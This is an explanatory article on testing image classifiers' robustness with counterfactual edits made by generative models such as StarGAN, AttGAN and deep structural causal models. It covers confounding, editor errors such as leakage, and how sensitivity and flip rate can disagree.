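# Testing classifier robustness with counterfactual image edits made by conditional generative models

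## What is a counterfactual image edit, and what does it test?

A counterfactual image edit is an altered version of a picture that shows how it would have looked if one thing about the scene, or about how the picture was taken, had been different. For example, it might show the same face with blond hair instead of brown, or the same chest X-rayed by a different machine. To test an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, researchers change one property, run the classifier on both versions and compare the outputs. Such tests are useful in medicine because classifiers that do well on familiar data often fail on new scanners or new patient groups, and a hospital may lack the labelled images it would need to find this out beforehand (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026, *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*).

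A classifier is a function f that takes an image x and returns a score. For a smile classifier, the score might lie between 0 and 1, with higher values meaning a smile is more likely. The user picks a threshold c, and the classifier predicts "smiling" whenever f(x) is at least c. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, trained a smile classifier on photographs of celebrities, set the threshold at 0.5 and classified about 89% of images correctly. An edit can change the score without changing the predicted class. At that threshold, a drop from 0.95 to 0.70 leaves the class the same, but a smaller drop from 0.52 to 0.48 changes it.

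A classifier is robust here if its output stays stable under changes that should not matter. People judge which changes those are based on the task. Denton and colleagues expect a smile classifier to react to the shape of the mouth, and they treat a reaction to hair colour as a possible sign of bias. As a running example, suppose someone wants to know whether eyeglasses change a smile classifier's output. Glasses do not affect whether a person is smiling, so a robust classifier should give the same face the same score with and without them.

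### Comparing people with and without glasses

An obvious method is to collect photographs, split them by whether the person wears glasses, and compare the classifier's average scores. Suppose the collection has 1,000 pictures, some formal portraits and some snapshots, and glasses have no effect on the classifier's scores. The average score is 0.4 for formal portraits, because people smile less in them, and 0.8 for snapshots.

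| | Formal portraits | Snapshots | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| With glasses | 150 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Without glasses | 200 | 600 | 0.7 |

The comparison yields a gap of 0.2 that glasses don't cause. The gap arises because glasses and formal portraits go together in this collection, perhaps because older people sit for more portraits and wear glasses more often. This is called confounding, where a common cause or biased data collection makes two attributes occur together although neither changes the other.

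The same problem occurs in real audits. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) examines portraits of parliamentarians that earlier researchers had used to measure errors in gender classification. Very few of the men had long hair, and almost none of the light-skinned women had short hair, so hair length was correlated with skin colour and could have produced part of the difference in errors. When Balakrishnan and colleagues varied the attributes separately on synthetic faces, they found effects of gender, hair length, age and facial hair, whereas the comparison of real photographs had pointed to gender and skin colour. The disagreement shows that the choice of method can change the conclusion, but not which method is right, since synthetic faces have their own problems. Balakrishnan and colleagues also grant that group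 comparisons are useful for finding out who suffers more errors within a given population, which is a different question.

Looking at portraits and snapshots separately would fix the glasses comparison, because the example has only one common cause and that cause is labelled. In real photographs, the possible common causes include lighting, pose, camera, age and occasion, and the list has no obvious end. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, doubt that anyone can account for all of them in most cases.

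A correlation in the training data does not prove that the classifier uses it. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones on images where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. With enough data, the network did not use colour, so recolouring a bar did not change its prediction. A correlation-based method for explaining networks still gave colour an importance score of 1.0.

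### Small pixel changes, blur and brightness

Much robustness research changes the image itself, which avoids comparing different people, but it changes something other than glasses. In the best-known version, an adversary may add a small disturbance to every pixel. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) first fix a set S of allowed disturbances δ, typically all those that change no pixel by more than a chosen bound. They then look for the δ in S that maximizes the classifier's loss on the altered image x + δ.

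Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, used tiny bounds of half a step and two steps on a brightness scale of 255. A dark spectacle frame on pale skin might change the pixels under it by a hundred steps or more, so adding such glasses to a bare face would exceed these bounds. A classifier's resistance to attacks within the bounds therefore doesn't establish how strongly it reacts to glasses. Mądry and colleagues themselves call richer notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for research. Later work on face recognition suggests that robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to another in practice. Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *StyleAT*, found that defences designed for other threats did little to protect recognition systems against slight, deliberately chosen changes of age or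 pose.

Common corruptions are the other standard test. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and altered brightness, at five strengths each, and measured average accuracy on the damaged images. No adversary picks the damage, so this tests average-case robustness, whereas the pixel attack tests the worst case. They also defined perturbation robustness as the probability that the prediction on a slightly disturbed image equals the prediction on the original. This is similar in form to the measure needed for the glasses question, because it compares the classifier's own predictions and requires no correct label. But the disturbances are still changes such as blurs and tilts, so they don't test the effect of adding glasses to a face.

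The evidence mostly suggests that a classifier that copes with blur won't necessarily cope with other changes. In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested 204 object classifiers under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial pixel changes was at best a weak predictor of robustness to naturally occurring differences between datasets. Some robustness did carry over to video, where models trained against bounded pixel attacks held up better across neighbouring frames than their ordinary accuracy would suggest. On average, though, they were still less accurate on those frames than comparable models without that training. In 2026, Stammel and colleagues raised a similar concern about medical imaging. They added that developers routinely brighten, blur and rotate images during training, so testing with the same changes can make a classifier look more robust than it is.

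### The true counterfactual

To say exactly what the glasses test should compare takes a few definitions. An attribute A is a property of the scene, or of the way somebody took the picture, that can vary. Here A = 1 stands for glasses and A = 0 for none. U stands for all the other circumstances that A does not cause, such as the person's face and expression, the light, the camera and the occasion. The generating process g is the real mechanism, running from the scene through the lens to the stored file, that turns attributes and circumstances into an image:

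x = g(A, U)

The true counterfactual is the image that the same process would have produced with another value a′ of the attribute and the same U:

x* = g(a′, U)

Other pixels can change even when U is held fixed. Glasses cast shadows, catch reflections and slightly distort the eyes behind them, and x* should include all these effects. It should also include changes to any other attributes that the altered one causes. In an example from *Counterfactual Image Editing* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2024), age affects grey hair but not gender, although the dataset happens to contain older men and younger women. A correct edit that makes a young woman older may therefore turn her hair grey but must not change her gender, even if the data contain few old women.

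A structural causal model writes such assumptions down as equations, one for each variable, stating how its causes and some independent noise produce it. For the invented collection, with S for the occasion, the equations might read:

S = U₁
A = h(S, U₂)
x = g(A, S, U₃)

In the second line, the occasion influences whether people wear glasses. (The short form x = g(A, U) includes S among the other circumstances, U.) An intervention, written do(A = a), replaces the second line with A = a, whatever the occasion, and leaves the other equations unchanged. Goyal and colleagues note that this assumes one can change a single attribute and leave the rest alone. The assumption fails when attributes exclude each other. For example, making a bald man blond also means giving him hair.

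With these pieces one can separate three quantities that ordinary talk about "the effect of glasses" runs together.

Conditioning averages the score over the unedited photographs in which A = 1, written E[f(x) | A = 1]. These photographs show people who happened to wear glasses, most of them in formal portraits. In the table, the average score is 0.5 with glasses and 0.7 without.

An intervention that sets A = 1 averages f(g(1, U)) over everyone's circumstances, as though all 1,000 people had put on glasses before being photographed. This average is written E[f(x) | do(A = 1)]. The average of f is 0.4 on formal portraits, which make up 35% of the collection, and 0.8 on the other photos, so the overall average is 0.35 × 0.4 + 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.66. It is also 0.66 when everyone's glasses are taken off, so the effect is zero, as it should be for a classifier that ignores glasses.

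The counterfactual compares f(g(1, u)) with f(g(0, u)) for one image, with its own circumstances u. This comparison can reveal effects that a population average hides. If glasses raised the score by 0.1 on half the faces and lowered it by 0.1 on the other half, the average effect of the intervention would be zero, even though every score would have changed.

Parafita and Vitrià (2019), in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, illustrate the difference between an intervention and a counterfactual with a floor that rain or a sprinkler can make wet. An intervention question asks whether the floor will be slippery if somebody turns the sprinkler off, and the answer depends on how likely rain is. A counterfactual question asks whether the floor would have been slippery today if the sprinkler had been off, given that it was slippery, the sprinkler was on and no rain fell. The answer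 is no. To reach it, one first infers the hidden circumstances from what happened, then changes the sprinkler, then works out the consequences under the same circumstances.

An image often does not contain enough information to infer the hidden circumstances behind it. A photograph of someone in dark sunglasses does not show the shape of their eyes, so many different faces without sunglasses are compatible with it. Pan and Bareinboim therefore define the counterfactual of a given image as a probability distribution over images, and a single edit is one draw from that distribution. The three levels also form a hierarchy, in which data from a lower level are generally not enough to answer a question at a higher one. A collection of labelled photographs belongs to the lowest level.

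### Tests and explanations

The word "counterfactual" has a second use in research on classifiers, which is easy to confuse with the first because both involve pairs of similar images. To produce a counterfactual explanation, researchers search for a change to an image that makes the classifier assign a different class, and they treat that change as a clue to what the classifier relies on. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) gives the example of altering a handwritten 3 until a digit classifier classifies it as an 8. Some methods, such as one described in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), guide the search with the classifier's gradients, which indicate how to alter each pixel to change the score.

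In a robustness test, the tester chooses an attribute, such as glasses, edits the image without using the classifier, and only then checks the classifier's score. The prediction may stay the same, which is the desired result for glasses. A search for an explanation, by contrast, succeeds only if the prediction changes. The two also have different standards for a good image. For the search, *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that the most informative image need not be the most realistic one, so long as it stays close to the original and the classifier accepts it as the other class. In a robustness test, the edited image must resemble x* for the score to be useful. Parafita and Vitrià call the difference between the two methods subtle but decisive, because a search for a changed outcome may alter an incidental feature along with the one that matters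 and attribute the change to the wrong one.

### A second model in the test

All of this assumes that the tester can compute g(a′, U). This is easy for coloured bars drawn by a program. For glasses, the tester could photograph volunteers with and without them, although their expressions would change slightly between shots. But nobody can photograph a person today as they would look thirty years older, or rescan the patients in an archive on another hospital's scanner. For most images, g is unknown and the only evidence of U is in the pixels.

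Testers therefore replace the real process with a learned generative model, the editor. The editor takes the image x and the target value a′ and returns x̂, an approximation of the true counterfactual x*. The test measures f(x̂) − f(x) instead of the quantity of interest, f(x*) − f(x), so the result depends on both the classifier f and the editor.

An editor trained on the invented collection might have learned to associate glasses with formal portraits, and might straighten the mouth a little whenever it adds them. A classifier that ignores glasses would then be scored as less robust because it responds to the mouth. If the editor instead draws frames so faint that they barely show, a classifier that depends heavily on glasses will look robust. Denton and colleagues note that a large change in score may mean that the classifier responds to the attribute, or that the two images differ in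 some other way that it responds to. In their experiments, adding make-up to a face often changed the hair as well. Goyal and colleagues expected a learned editor to reduce confounding without removing it completely, and admitted that they could not guarantee a correct approximation.

Most counterfactual image edits come from three families of generative model. All three produce an image from a latent code, a vector that ideally holds everything the attribute labels leave out. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns latent codes into images, against a second network that learns to tell those images from real ones. A variational autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an image into a distribution over latent codes and a decoder that rebuilds the image from one of those codes. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and produces a new image by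 starting from noise and removing it in many small steps.

Stammel and colleagues edit images with a variational autoencoder, which closely follows the order of the sprinkler calculation. It infers the latent code of a given X-ray, swaps the scanner label and decodes the same code with the new label. The code stands in for U and the decoder for g, so the quality of the edit is limited by how well they approximate U and g.

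## How does a conditional generative model change one attribute of an image?

The true counterfactual x* is almost never available, so designers usually cannot train an editor on correct answers. CelebA, a common training set for face editors, holds 202,599 photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no labels each, but it has no pairs that show the same person at the same moment with and without glasses. Designers therefore train editors on other objectives in place of a comparison with x*, and the choice of objectives determines which errors training can correct.

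Researchers developed four main designs between roughly 2017 and 2023. Designs built on autoencoders are still used for robustness tests, including Stammel and colleagues' 2026 tests of medical classifiers. In *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024), Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues compared autoencoders and GANs within causal models and found that autoencoders with several layers of codes did best on most datasets and measures. The older GAN editors matter mainly because the method began with them, though the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) still covers one of them, StarGAN, and its successor. By 2024, diffusion models, usually steered by text, had become the leading method for ordinary photo editing.

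### Image-to-image GANs

Choi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *StarGAN*, trained a single generator G that takes a photograph x and a list of target labels a′ and outputs an edited image G(x, a′). A discriminator network judges the result in two ways. Its output D estimates the probability that an image is real, and its output C predicts the image's labels. The generator's objective, which training minimizes, combines three losses:

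L = L_adv + L_cls + 10 · L_cyc

L_adv = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(x, a′)))]

L_cls = E[−log C(a′ | G(x, a′))]

L_cyc = E‖x − G(G(x, a′), a)‖₁

Here a is the list of original labels, and E averages over photographs and randomly chosen target labels. The adversarial loss, L_adv, falls when D rates the edited images as real. In their experiments, Choi and colleagues used a variant that trains more stably. The classification loss, L_cls, falls when C, which is trained on real photographs, assigns the target labels to the edited image. The cycle loss, L_cyc, measures the pixel-by-pixel difference between x and the image produced by editing x and then editing it back to its original labels. Choi and colleagues added it because an image can look real and carry the right labels without showing the same person.

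AttGAN (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2017) appeared five days after StarGAN and has similar components. Its generator consists of an encoder, which turns the photograph into a latent code, and a decoder, which turns the code and a list of labels into an image. Instead of StarGAN's round trip, it uses a plain reconstruction loss, which trains the decoder to return the original photograph when given its code and its own labels. He, Zuo and colleagues also removed the losses one at a time. Without the classification loss, the network returned its input. Without the reconstruction loss, the attributes were correct, but the faces belonged to different people. Without the adversarial loss, the output was the input plus some noise, which was enough for the label classifier to predict the new attribute. He, Zuo and colleagues suspect that the generator had in effect learned an adversarial pixel attack.

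None of these losses contains x*, and it is easy to construct a wrong editor that satisfies them all. Suppose the earlier editor, which straightens the mouth a little whenever it adds glasses, also restores the curve whenever it removes them. When it adds glasses, the edited face looks real and C detects the glasses. Removing them returns the original image, so the cycle loss is zero. In the invented collection of portraits and snapshots, people with glasses smile less, so the straighter mouth even makes the edited faces more typical of real faces with glasses. This is leakage, an unintended change to another attribute that usually accompanies the target in the training data.

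The cycle loss can also penalize a correct edit. Dark sunglasses hide the eyes, so a true counterfactual with sunglasses doesn't contain the information needed to restore the eyes. An editor can lower its cycle loss by drawing lenses that are slightly too transparent. AttGAN's reconstruction loss avoids this problem because it applies only when the labels stay the same. For the same reason, it doesn't directly constrain the mouth when the glasses label changes. He and colleagues suggest that a model that learns to preserve details in reconstruction will also preserve them in editing, since both tasks use the same encoder and decoder. That seems plausible, but no term in the objective guarantees it.

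These editors often do better than their objectives require. When He and colleagues added moustaches to women, two competing editors made the women look like men, while AttGAN kept them recognizably female, although its training data contained few or no such faces. These are selected examples. In a broader measurement, He and colleagues used a separate attribute predictor, a classifier that judges which attributes an edited face shows, and AttGAN disturbed the other attributes slightly more than StarGAN did. They considered AttGAN's images more natural, but for a robustness test it matters more that the other attributes stay unchanged.

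StarGAN also produces only one output for each face and target label, as *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* notes. If it gives a face thin frames, the test doesn't show how the classifier handles sunglasses. StarGAN v2 replaces the target label with a style code, so it can produce varied results for the same request. Similarly, He and colleagues extended AttGAN with controls for the style of an attribute, using eyeglasses as their motivating example.

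### Directions in latent space

A tester can also start from an ordinary GAN trained without labels. In such a GAN, nearby latent codes z usually give similar faces. To add glasses to a face, the tester finds a direction in the space of codes along which faces gain glasses, then moves the face's code in that direction.

An early way to find the direction for an attribute was to average the codes of faces with the attribute, average the codes of faces without it, and subtract. Zhenliang He and colleagues tested an editor of this kind, called VAE/GAN, by asking it to change the hair colour of three men to or from blond, and all three became women in the edited images. Most blond people in the training photographs are women, so the difference between the averages contained sex as well as hair colour.

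Denton and colleagues, whose smile classifier appeared earlier, used a more careful version:

1. They trained a GAN on face photographs.
2. They froze it, generated faces from random codes, and trained an encoder to recover each code from its face by minimizing E‖z − Enc(G(z))‖.
3. They ran labelled photographs through the encoder and fitted a linear classifier to the resulting codes, so that a flat boundary separated, say, the codes of young faces from the rest.
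4. They took the direction d at right angles to that boundary, scaled it to length 1, and generated G(z + λd) for values of λ between −1 and 1.

Moving along d, the normal to the boundary, is the quickest way to change the linear classifier's output, but it can change other attributes too. If glasses and formal portraits often occur together, both help to separate the codes, and d may point partly towards each. Denton and colleagues reduced this problem by balancing the examples so that faces with and without the attribute had the same proportions of smiling faces and of each gender. But balancing requires a label for the correlated attribute, and CelebA has no label for the occasion of a photograph. The step size is also somewhat arbitrary. A step of λ = 1 along the direction for "young" doesn't correspond to a number of years, and a step of the same length along the direction for make-up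 may change the face much more or much less.

Applying the method to an existing photograph adds inversion error. The photograph must first go through the encoder, and the image the generator makes from the inferred code, G(Enc(x)), is generally not quite x. The encoder has only learned from generated faces, and the loss compares codes rather than images. The generator may also have no code at all for an unusual hat or background. The total change in the classifier's score f then has two parts:

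f(G(z + λd)) − f(x) = [f(G(z + λd)) − f(G(z))] + [f(G(z)) − f(x)], with z = Enc(x)

The first bracket is the effect of moving along d. The second is the effect of inversion, which would be there even without an edit. Suppose the score is 0.80 for the photograph, 0.72 for its reconstruction and 0.70 for the edited face. A tester who compares the edited face with the photograph finds a drop of 0.10, but 0.08 of it comes from inversion.

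Denton and colleagues avoided the second bracket by drawing codes at random and comparing two generated faces. The drawback is that the classifier is no longer tested on photographs of real people. Some inversion error remains in the direction d, because they fitted d to codes that the encoder inferred from photographs.

### Conditional variational autoencoders

A conditional variational autoencoder gives the attribute labels to both its encoder and its decoder. The encoder then outputs a probability distribution q(z | x, a) over latent codes, and the decoder outputs a distribution p(x | z, a) over images. Training maximizes

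E_q[log p(x | z, a)] − KL(q(z | x, a) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild the image from the image's code and true labels. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the inferred codes differ from a fixed distribution p(z), usually a standard normal distribution, that does not depend on the labels. To edit a photograph, the tester infers z using the true label, then decodes the same z with the other label. Goyal and colleagues used this procedure and a variant in which they drew z at random and decoded it twice, once with each label.

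During training, the decoder always receives the image's own label, so the objective doesn't directly measure what happens when the code and label disagree. If the code already records that a person wears glasses, the decoder can rebuild the image without using the label, and changing the label then changes nothing. The tester gets almost the same face and almost the same score, and may conclude that the classifier is robust to glasses.

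The KL term discourages this because it penalizes information in the code but not in the label, so leaving the glasses out of the code reduces the penalty. But training balances this penalty against reconstruction quality. De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, found that a decoder can follow the label when it generates new images from random codes but ignore a changed label when it edits an existing image. This is likely because a code inferred from a real image, unlike a random code, retains traces of the old attribute.

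De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues addressed this with a second round of training that did include swaps. They changed attributes at random, decoded, and adjusted the autoencoder until attribute predictors recovered the new values from the resulting images, without letting it become worse at modelling real images. For edits to brain volume in brain scans, the average error fell from about 64 to about 25 millilitres. However, they measured this improvement with the same predictors that had guided the training. The extra objective also resembles StarGAN's classification loss and has the same weakness. If a predictor relies on a feature that merely occurs alongside the attribute, changing that feature also improves the score.

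Other editors are designed to remove the attribute from the code altogether. Fader Networks (2017) does this by training its encoder against a second network that learns to predict the attributes from the code. Zhenliang He and colleagues, who developed AttGAN, argue that this removes too much information. They found Fader Networks' results blurry, particularly for added eyeglasses, and when they imposed the same requirement on AttGAN, the shapes of noses and mouths changed. They were promoting a rival method, but there is also a more basic reason to expect these problems.

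In the invented collection, 150 of the 200 people with glasses sit for formal portraits, compared with 200 of the 800 without. Suppose an autoencoder models both groups perfectly and its codes are fully independent of the glasses label. The 800 codes from people without glasses then have the same distribution as the codes from people with glasses. If the tester decodes those 800 codes with the glasses label, the resulting images must have the same distribution as the real photographs with glasses, so 75% of them, or 600, will be formal portraits. Only 200 were formal before the edit, so at least 400 snapshots have turned into portraits while gaining glasses. The average smile score falls from 0.7 to 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5. This drop of 0.2 equals the misleading gap between the unedited photographs with and without glasses. Goyal and colleagues warn that an autoencoder used to add a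 bicycle to a street scene may also add cars, because the two often occur together.

The solution is to also give the autoencoder a label for the occasion. The code can then leave out both the glasses and the occasion, and the tester can change one label while keeping the other fixed.

### Deep structural causal models

Once several attributes are labelled, somebody has to decide which of them should stay fixed during an edit and which should change. A deep structural causal model makes that decision explicit. Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, start from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, which the researcher must supply. They then train a neural network for each equation of the structural causal model, including the one for the image. Its inputs are the variable's direct causes, or parents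 (pa), and its noise. Editing follows the three steps of the sprinkler calculation:

- Abduction: infer the noise behind the observed image and attributes.
- Action: set the chosen attribute to its new value.
- Prediction: recompute everything downstream of that attribute with the same noise, ending with the image.

If ĝ is the learned network for the image, the edit is

x̂ = ĝ(ĝ⁻¹(x, pa), pa′)

where pa′ holds the parents' values after the action. The inner function recovers the noise from the image and its old attributes, and the outer one decodes that noise with the new attributes. Papers often write f for ĝ, which gives x′ = f(f⁻¹(x, pa), pa′), but this f is not the classifier.

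Pawlowski and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits in which they made thicker strokes cause greater brightness. Brightness i depends on thickness t and noise ε through

i = 191 · σ(0.5ε + 2t − 5) + 64

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Take a digit with thickness 2 and brightness 150. With average noise, ε = 0, such a digit would have a brightness of about 115, so this one is unusually bright, and solving the equation gives ε ≈ 1.6. That is abduction. The action sets the thickness to 4. Prediction puts t = 4 and ε = 1.6 back into the equation and gives a brightness of about 251, slightly above the 246 of an average digit that thick. The image network then draws the same digit with thicker and brighter strokes.

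Because Pawlowski and colleagues had written the generating process, they could compare each edit with the true counterfactual. They increased the thickness by 2 and measured the average error per pixel. A model in which the image depended on neither attribute left the digit unchanged and had an error of 41.6. A conditional autoencoder that received both attributes, but had no arrow from thickness to brightness, thickened the strokes without brightening them and had an error of 31.8. The full causal model had an error of 17.6. The correct arrow therefore removed a good part of the error, but not all, in a case where the researchers knew the graph.

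For single numbers such as brightness, they used normalizing flows, networks that run exactly in both directions. For images they used a conditional autoencoder and split the noise in two. The latent code z holds the broad content, and a leftover term for each pixel holds whatever the decoder fails to reproduce. In the simplest version, which they used in their experiments, the edit reduces to

x̂ = x + [μ(z, pa′) − μ(z, pa)]

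where μ is the decoder's average output. The decoder only has to supply the difference between two reconstructions, and the fine detail comes from the original photograph. With unchanged attributes, the formula returns x itself, so the blur of an ordinary autoencoder mostly drops out. It can also leave things behind. If the decoder's reconstruction misses a thin metal frame, subtracting that reconstruction doesn't remove the frame, and the edited face will still have it.

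The image network can also be a GAN, as in ImageCFGen, which researchers have used to audit face classifiers. In a GAN, everything about the original image has to pass through the code. Melistas and colleagues found that they had to fine-tune their GANs on encoding images and reconstructing them from their codes before the edited images stayed close to the originals.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues replaced the simple autoencoder with a hierarchical one, which has many layers of codes, from coarse structure to fine detail. It receives the attributes at every layer. This gave sharp edits of brain scans and chest X-rays at 192 × 192 pixels. On digits with a known generating process, the error in brightness after an edit was about 2 on a scale that runs to 255, compared with 8 to 10 for the 2020 model.

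If the distribution p(z) ignores the attributes, several different codes may explain the same image equally well, which makes abduction ambiguous. Making p(z) depend on the attributes reduces the ambiguity, but then the code is no longer independent noise. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues built one version that keeps the code independent and another that treats it as partly caused by the attributes, so that an edit can recompute it. The two versions performed similarly on the digits. In the second version, recomputing the code generally made the new attribute values more accurate than keeping it fixed did, but the edited digit was more likely to drift from the original. An editor for robustness tests needs both accurate attribute values and similarity to the original, and it isn't obvious how much of one a tester should give up for the other.

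These models depend on strong assumptions, of which Melistas and colleagues list three: the researcher knows the causal graph, no unobserved common causes connect the variables, and the networks are invertible, so that the noise can be recovered. In the glasses example, an unlabelled occasion would violate the second assumption. Pawlowski and colleagues also note that a network may fail to separate the roles of its inputs, and that the data may not determine a unique counterfactual. For brain scans, they suggest a partial check that compares an edit adding a few years with a real scan of the same person taken a few years later.

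The earlier system *CausalGAN* (Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) shows what a causal graph can do without abduction. Kocaoglu and colleagues first trained a network to produce labels in causal order, so that gender affects whether a person has a moustache but not the reverse. A GAN then generated a face from the labels. Besides the discriminator, it used a network that checked whether the face matched its labels. Another network, the Anti-Labeler, penalized faces whose labels were too easy to guess, which discouraged the generator from drawing the same few typical faces for each label. Conditioning on a moustache produced men, but when Kocaoglu and colleagues set the moustache by intervention, 42% of the faces were still labeled male, the same as without intervention, and the rest were women with moustaches.

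CelebA has no women with moustaches, so the generator had to combine features that never occurred together in training. The proof that CausalGAN works assumes that every combination of labels occurs in the data, and Kocaoglu and colleagues report that the model can generate women with moustaches only if they don't train it for very long. CausalGAN also generates new faces and has no step that infers the noise behind a given photograph, so it can estimate the average effect of an intervention but can't show how a particular person would have looked under it.

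In one experiment, they fitted the label network with a graph in which every pair of labels was connected, and then with all the arrows reversed. After training, both versions matched the label frequencies almost perfectly, but they imply different effects for interventions. So for any model that takes its graph from the researcher, a good fit to the data is no evidence that the arrows point the right way.

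### Should the hair turn grey?

A tester may want to know how a smile classifier would score a 50-year-old man with black hair if he were 65. StarGAN has only the labels "young" and "old" for age, so the closest available edit is to switch the label from "young" to "old". Choi and colleagues trained it on labels for age, gender and black, blond and brown hair. If the tester changes only the age label, black hair remains a target. During training, the classification loss penalized outputs in which C did not detect the target attributes, so the hair will tend to stay black. AttGAN would behave similarly, because its classification loss adds up the errors on 13 attributes, including black hair.

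If the designers had trained the editor on the age label alone, no loss would have penalised a change in hair colour. Many old faces in the photographs have grey hair, so the editor would probably turn the man's hair grey. It might also give him glasses or a tie, if those are common among the older celebrities in the collection. In both cases, whether the hair changes depends on which labels the designers included, not on any claim about how age affects hair. Melistas and colleagues show the reverse failure, in which an editor without a causal graph makes a bald man young but leaves him bald.

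In a deep structural causal model, the researcher draws an arrow from age to hair colour and trains a network for it. Suppose that each person's hair turns grey at a certain age T, and that T is spread evenly between 25 and 75 across the population. T is the noise variable. The man in the image still has black hair at 50, so the abduction step places his T between 50 and 75. The action step sets his age to 65. In the prediction step, his hair is grey if T is below 65, which has a probability of 15/25, or 60%. For people in general, the probability of grey hair at 65 would be 40/50, or 80%. The man's probability is lower because his black hair at 50 is evidence that he greys late. The model then decodes his image with the new age and hair colour, keeping the rest of his noise the same. A single edit shows only one of the two outcomes, so the tester should draw several and average the classifier's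 scores.

Whether the edit should turn the man's hair grey depends on what the tester wants to know. If the question is how the classifier would treat this man when he is older, the edit should include everything that age changes, often including hair colour. If the question is whether the classifier reacts to wrinkles and skin, the tester can set both attributes at once, do(age = 65, hair = black), which removes the arrow from age to hair in the causal graph. A deep structural causal model can generate the right edit for either question if its graph is correct. The two edits can give different scores for the same classifier, so a reported sensitivity to age is hard to interpret unless the tester states which edit was used.

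## How are edited images turned into a measure of robustness?

The classifier scores each image before and after an edit, and the tester reduces thousands of these score pairs to a single number. An average-case measure is the average change in score when the same edit is applied to every image. A worst-case measure records whether a search algorithm that controls the editor can find any edited image that the classifier gets wrong.

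The two families place different requirements on the editor. For an average, the edits only have to be right on the whole, because a few bad ones among thousands barely change the result. An error that recurs in every edit does change it. A search tries many edits of each image and keeps the most damaging one, so every image it can reach should be one that the real generating process could have produced.

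### Averages and flips

The simplest average-case score is the sensitivity, the average change in the classifier's output f when the editor turns x into x̂:

sensitivity = E[f(x̂) − f(x)]

A positive value means that the edit tends to raise the score. The flip rate ignores the size of the change and counts the images whose predicted class y differs after the edit:

flip rate = P(y(x̂) ≠ y(x))

Unlike these two scores, the change in accuracy requires knowing the correct class, because it compares the share of correct predictions before and after the edit. Testers usually keep the original label for the edited image, which works when they edit glasses to test a smile classifier, as long as the edit doesn't change the mouth. They can also use average precision, which depends on the order of the scores and not on a threshold. They rank the images from highest to lowest score, calculate for each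 true smile the share of true smiles among all images ranked at least as high, and average these shares.

These scores can disagree badly. Suppose a smile classifier with a threshold of 0.5 gives five faces the following scores:

| Face | Really smiling? | Without glasses | With glasses | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0.45 | 0.60 | +0.15 |
| B | Yes | 0.40 | 0.55 | +0.15 |
| C | Yes | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
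| D | No | 0.55 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| E | Yes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The changes add up to zero, so the sensitivity is zero. But four of the five predictions flip, so the flip rate is 80%. Accuracy is 60% before and after the edit, because adding glasses makes the predictions for B and D correct and those for A and C wrong. Average precision falls from 0.87 to 0.81. A tester who reported only sensitivity or accuracy would conclude that glasses make no difference to this classifier.

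Denton and colleagues write that the sensitivity will be close to zero only if the classifier is blind to the differences between the two images. The table is a counterexample. They mention the average of the absolute changes, E|f(x̂) − f(x)|, which would be 0.12 here because increases and decreases can't cancel, but they set it aside because they were looking for systematic bias. That makes sense in a bias audit, which tests whether glasses push people's scores in one direction. For robustness, A and C are both failures, even though their scores change in opposite directions.

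The flip rate misses even large changes in score that don't cross the threshold. It also depends on how many images lie near the threshold, so a classifier with many scores around 0.5 will have a higher flip rate than one with scores near 0 and 1, even if adding glasses shifts both classifiers' scores by the same amount. Denton and colleagues found larger changes in score, and bigger differences between attributes, among generated faces with scores between 0.3 and 0.7 than among all faces.

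Cancellation also happens with real classifiers. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, used their editor ImageCFGen to test a classifier that predicts whether a CelebA face carries the label "attractive". They drew 10,000 test images and, for each edit, kept only the faces that lacked the attribute. Their measure of bias is the share of images that flip to "attractive" minus the share that flip away from it:

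bias = P(0 → 1) − P(1 → 0)

The flip rate is the sum of the same two shares. For comparison, they also mirrored the images and made them brighter.

| Change to the image | Flip rate | Share of flips towards "attractive" | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored | 7.3% | 43.6% | −0.009 |
| Brighter | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |
| Bangs | 10.6% | 52.6% | 0.005 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |

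Brightening the image flips slightly more labels than giving the person brown hair and pale skin, but the flips go in both directions about equally often, so the measured bias is close to zero. Dash and colleagues rightly take this as evidence that brightening can't reveal the bias that the edits reveal. For robustness, the result means that almost one label in five depends on the picture's brightness. Mirroring the image, which should not affect the label, flips 7.3% of labels. Against that reference level, a flip rate of 10% for bangs is less alarming than it sounds.

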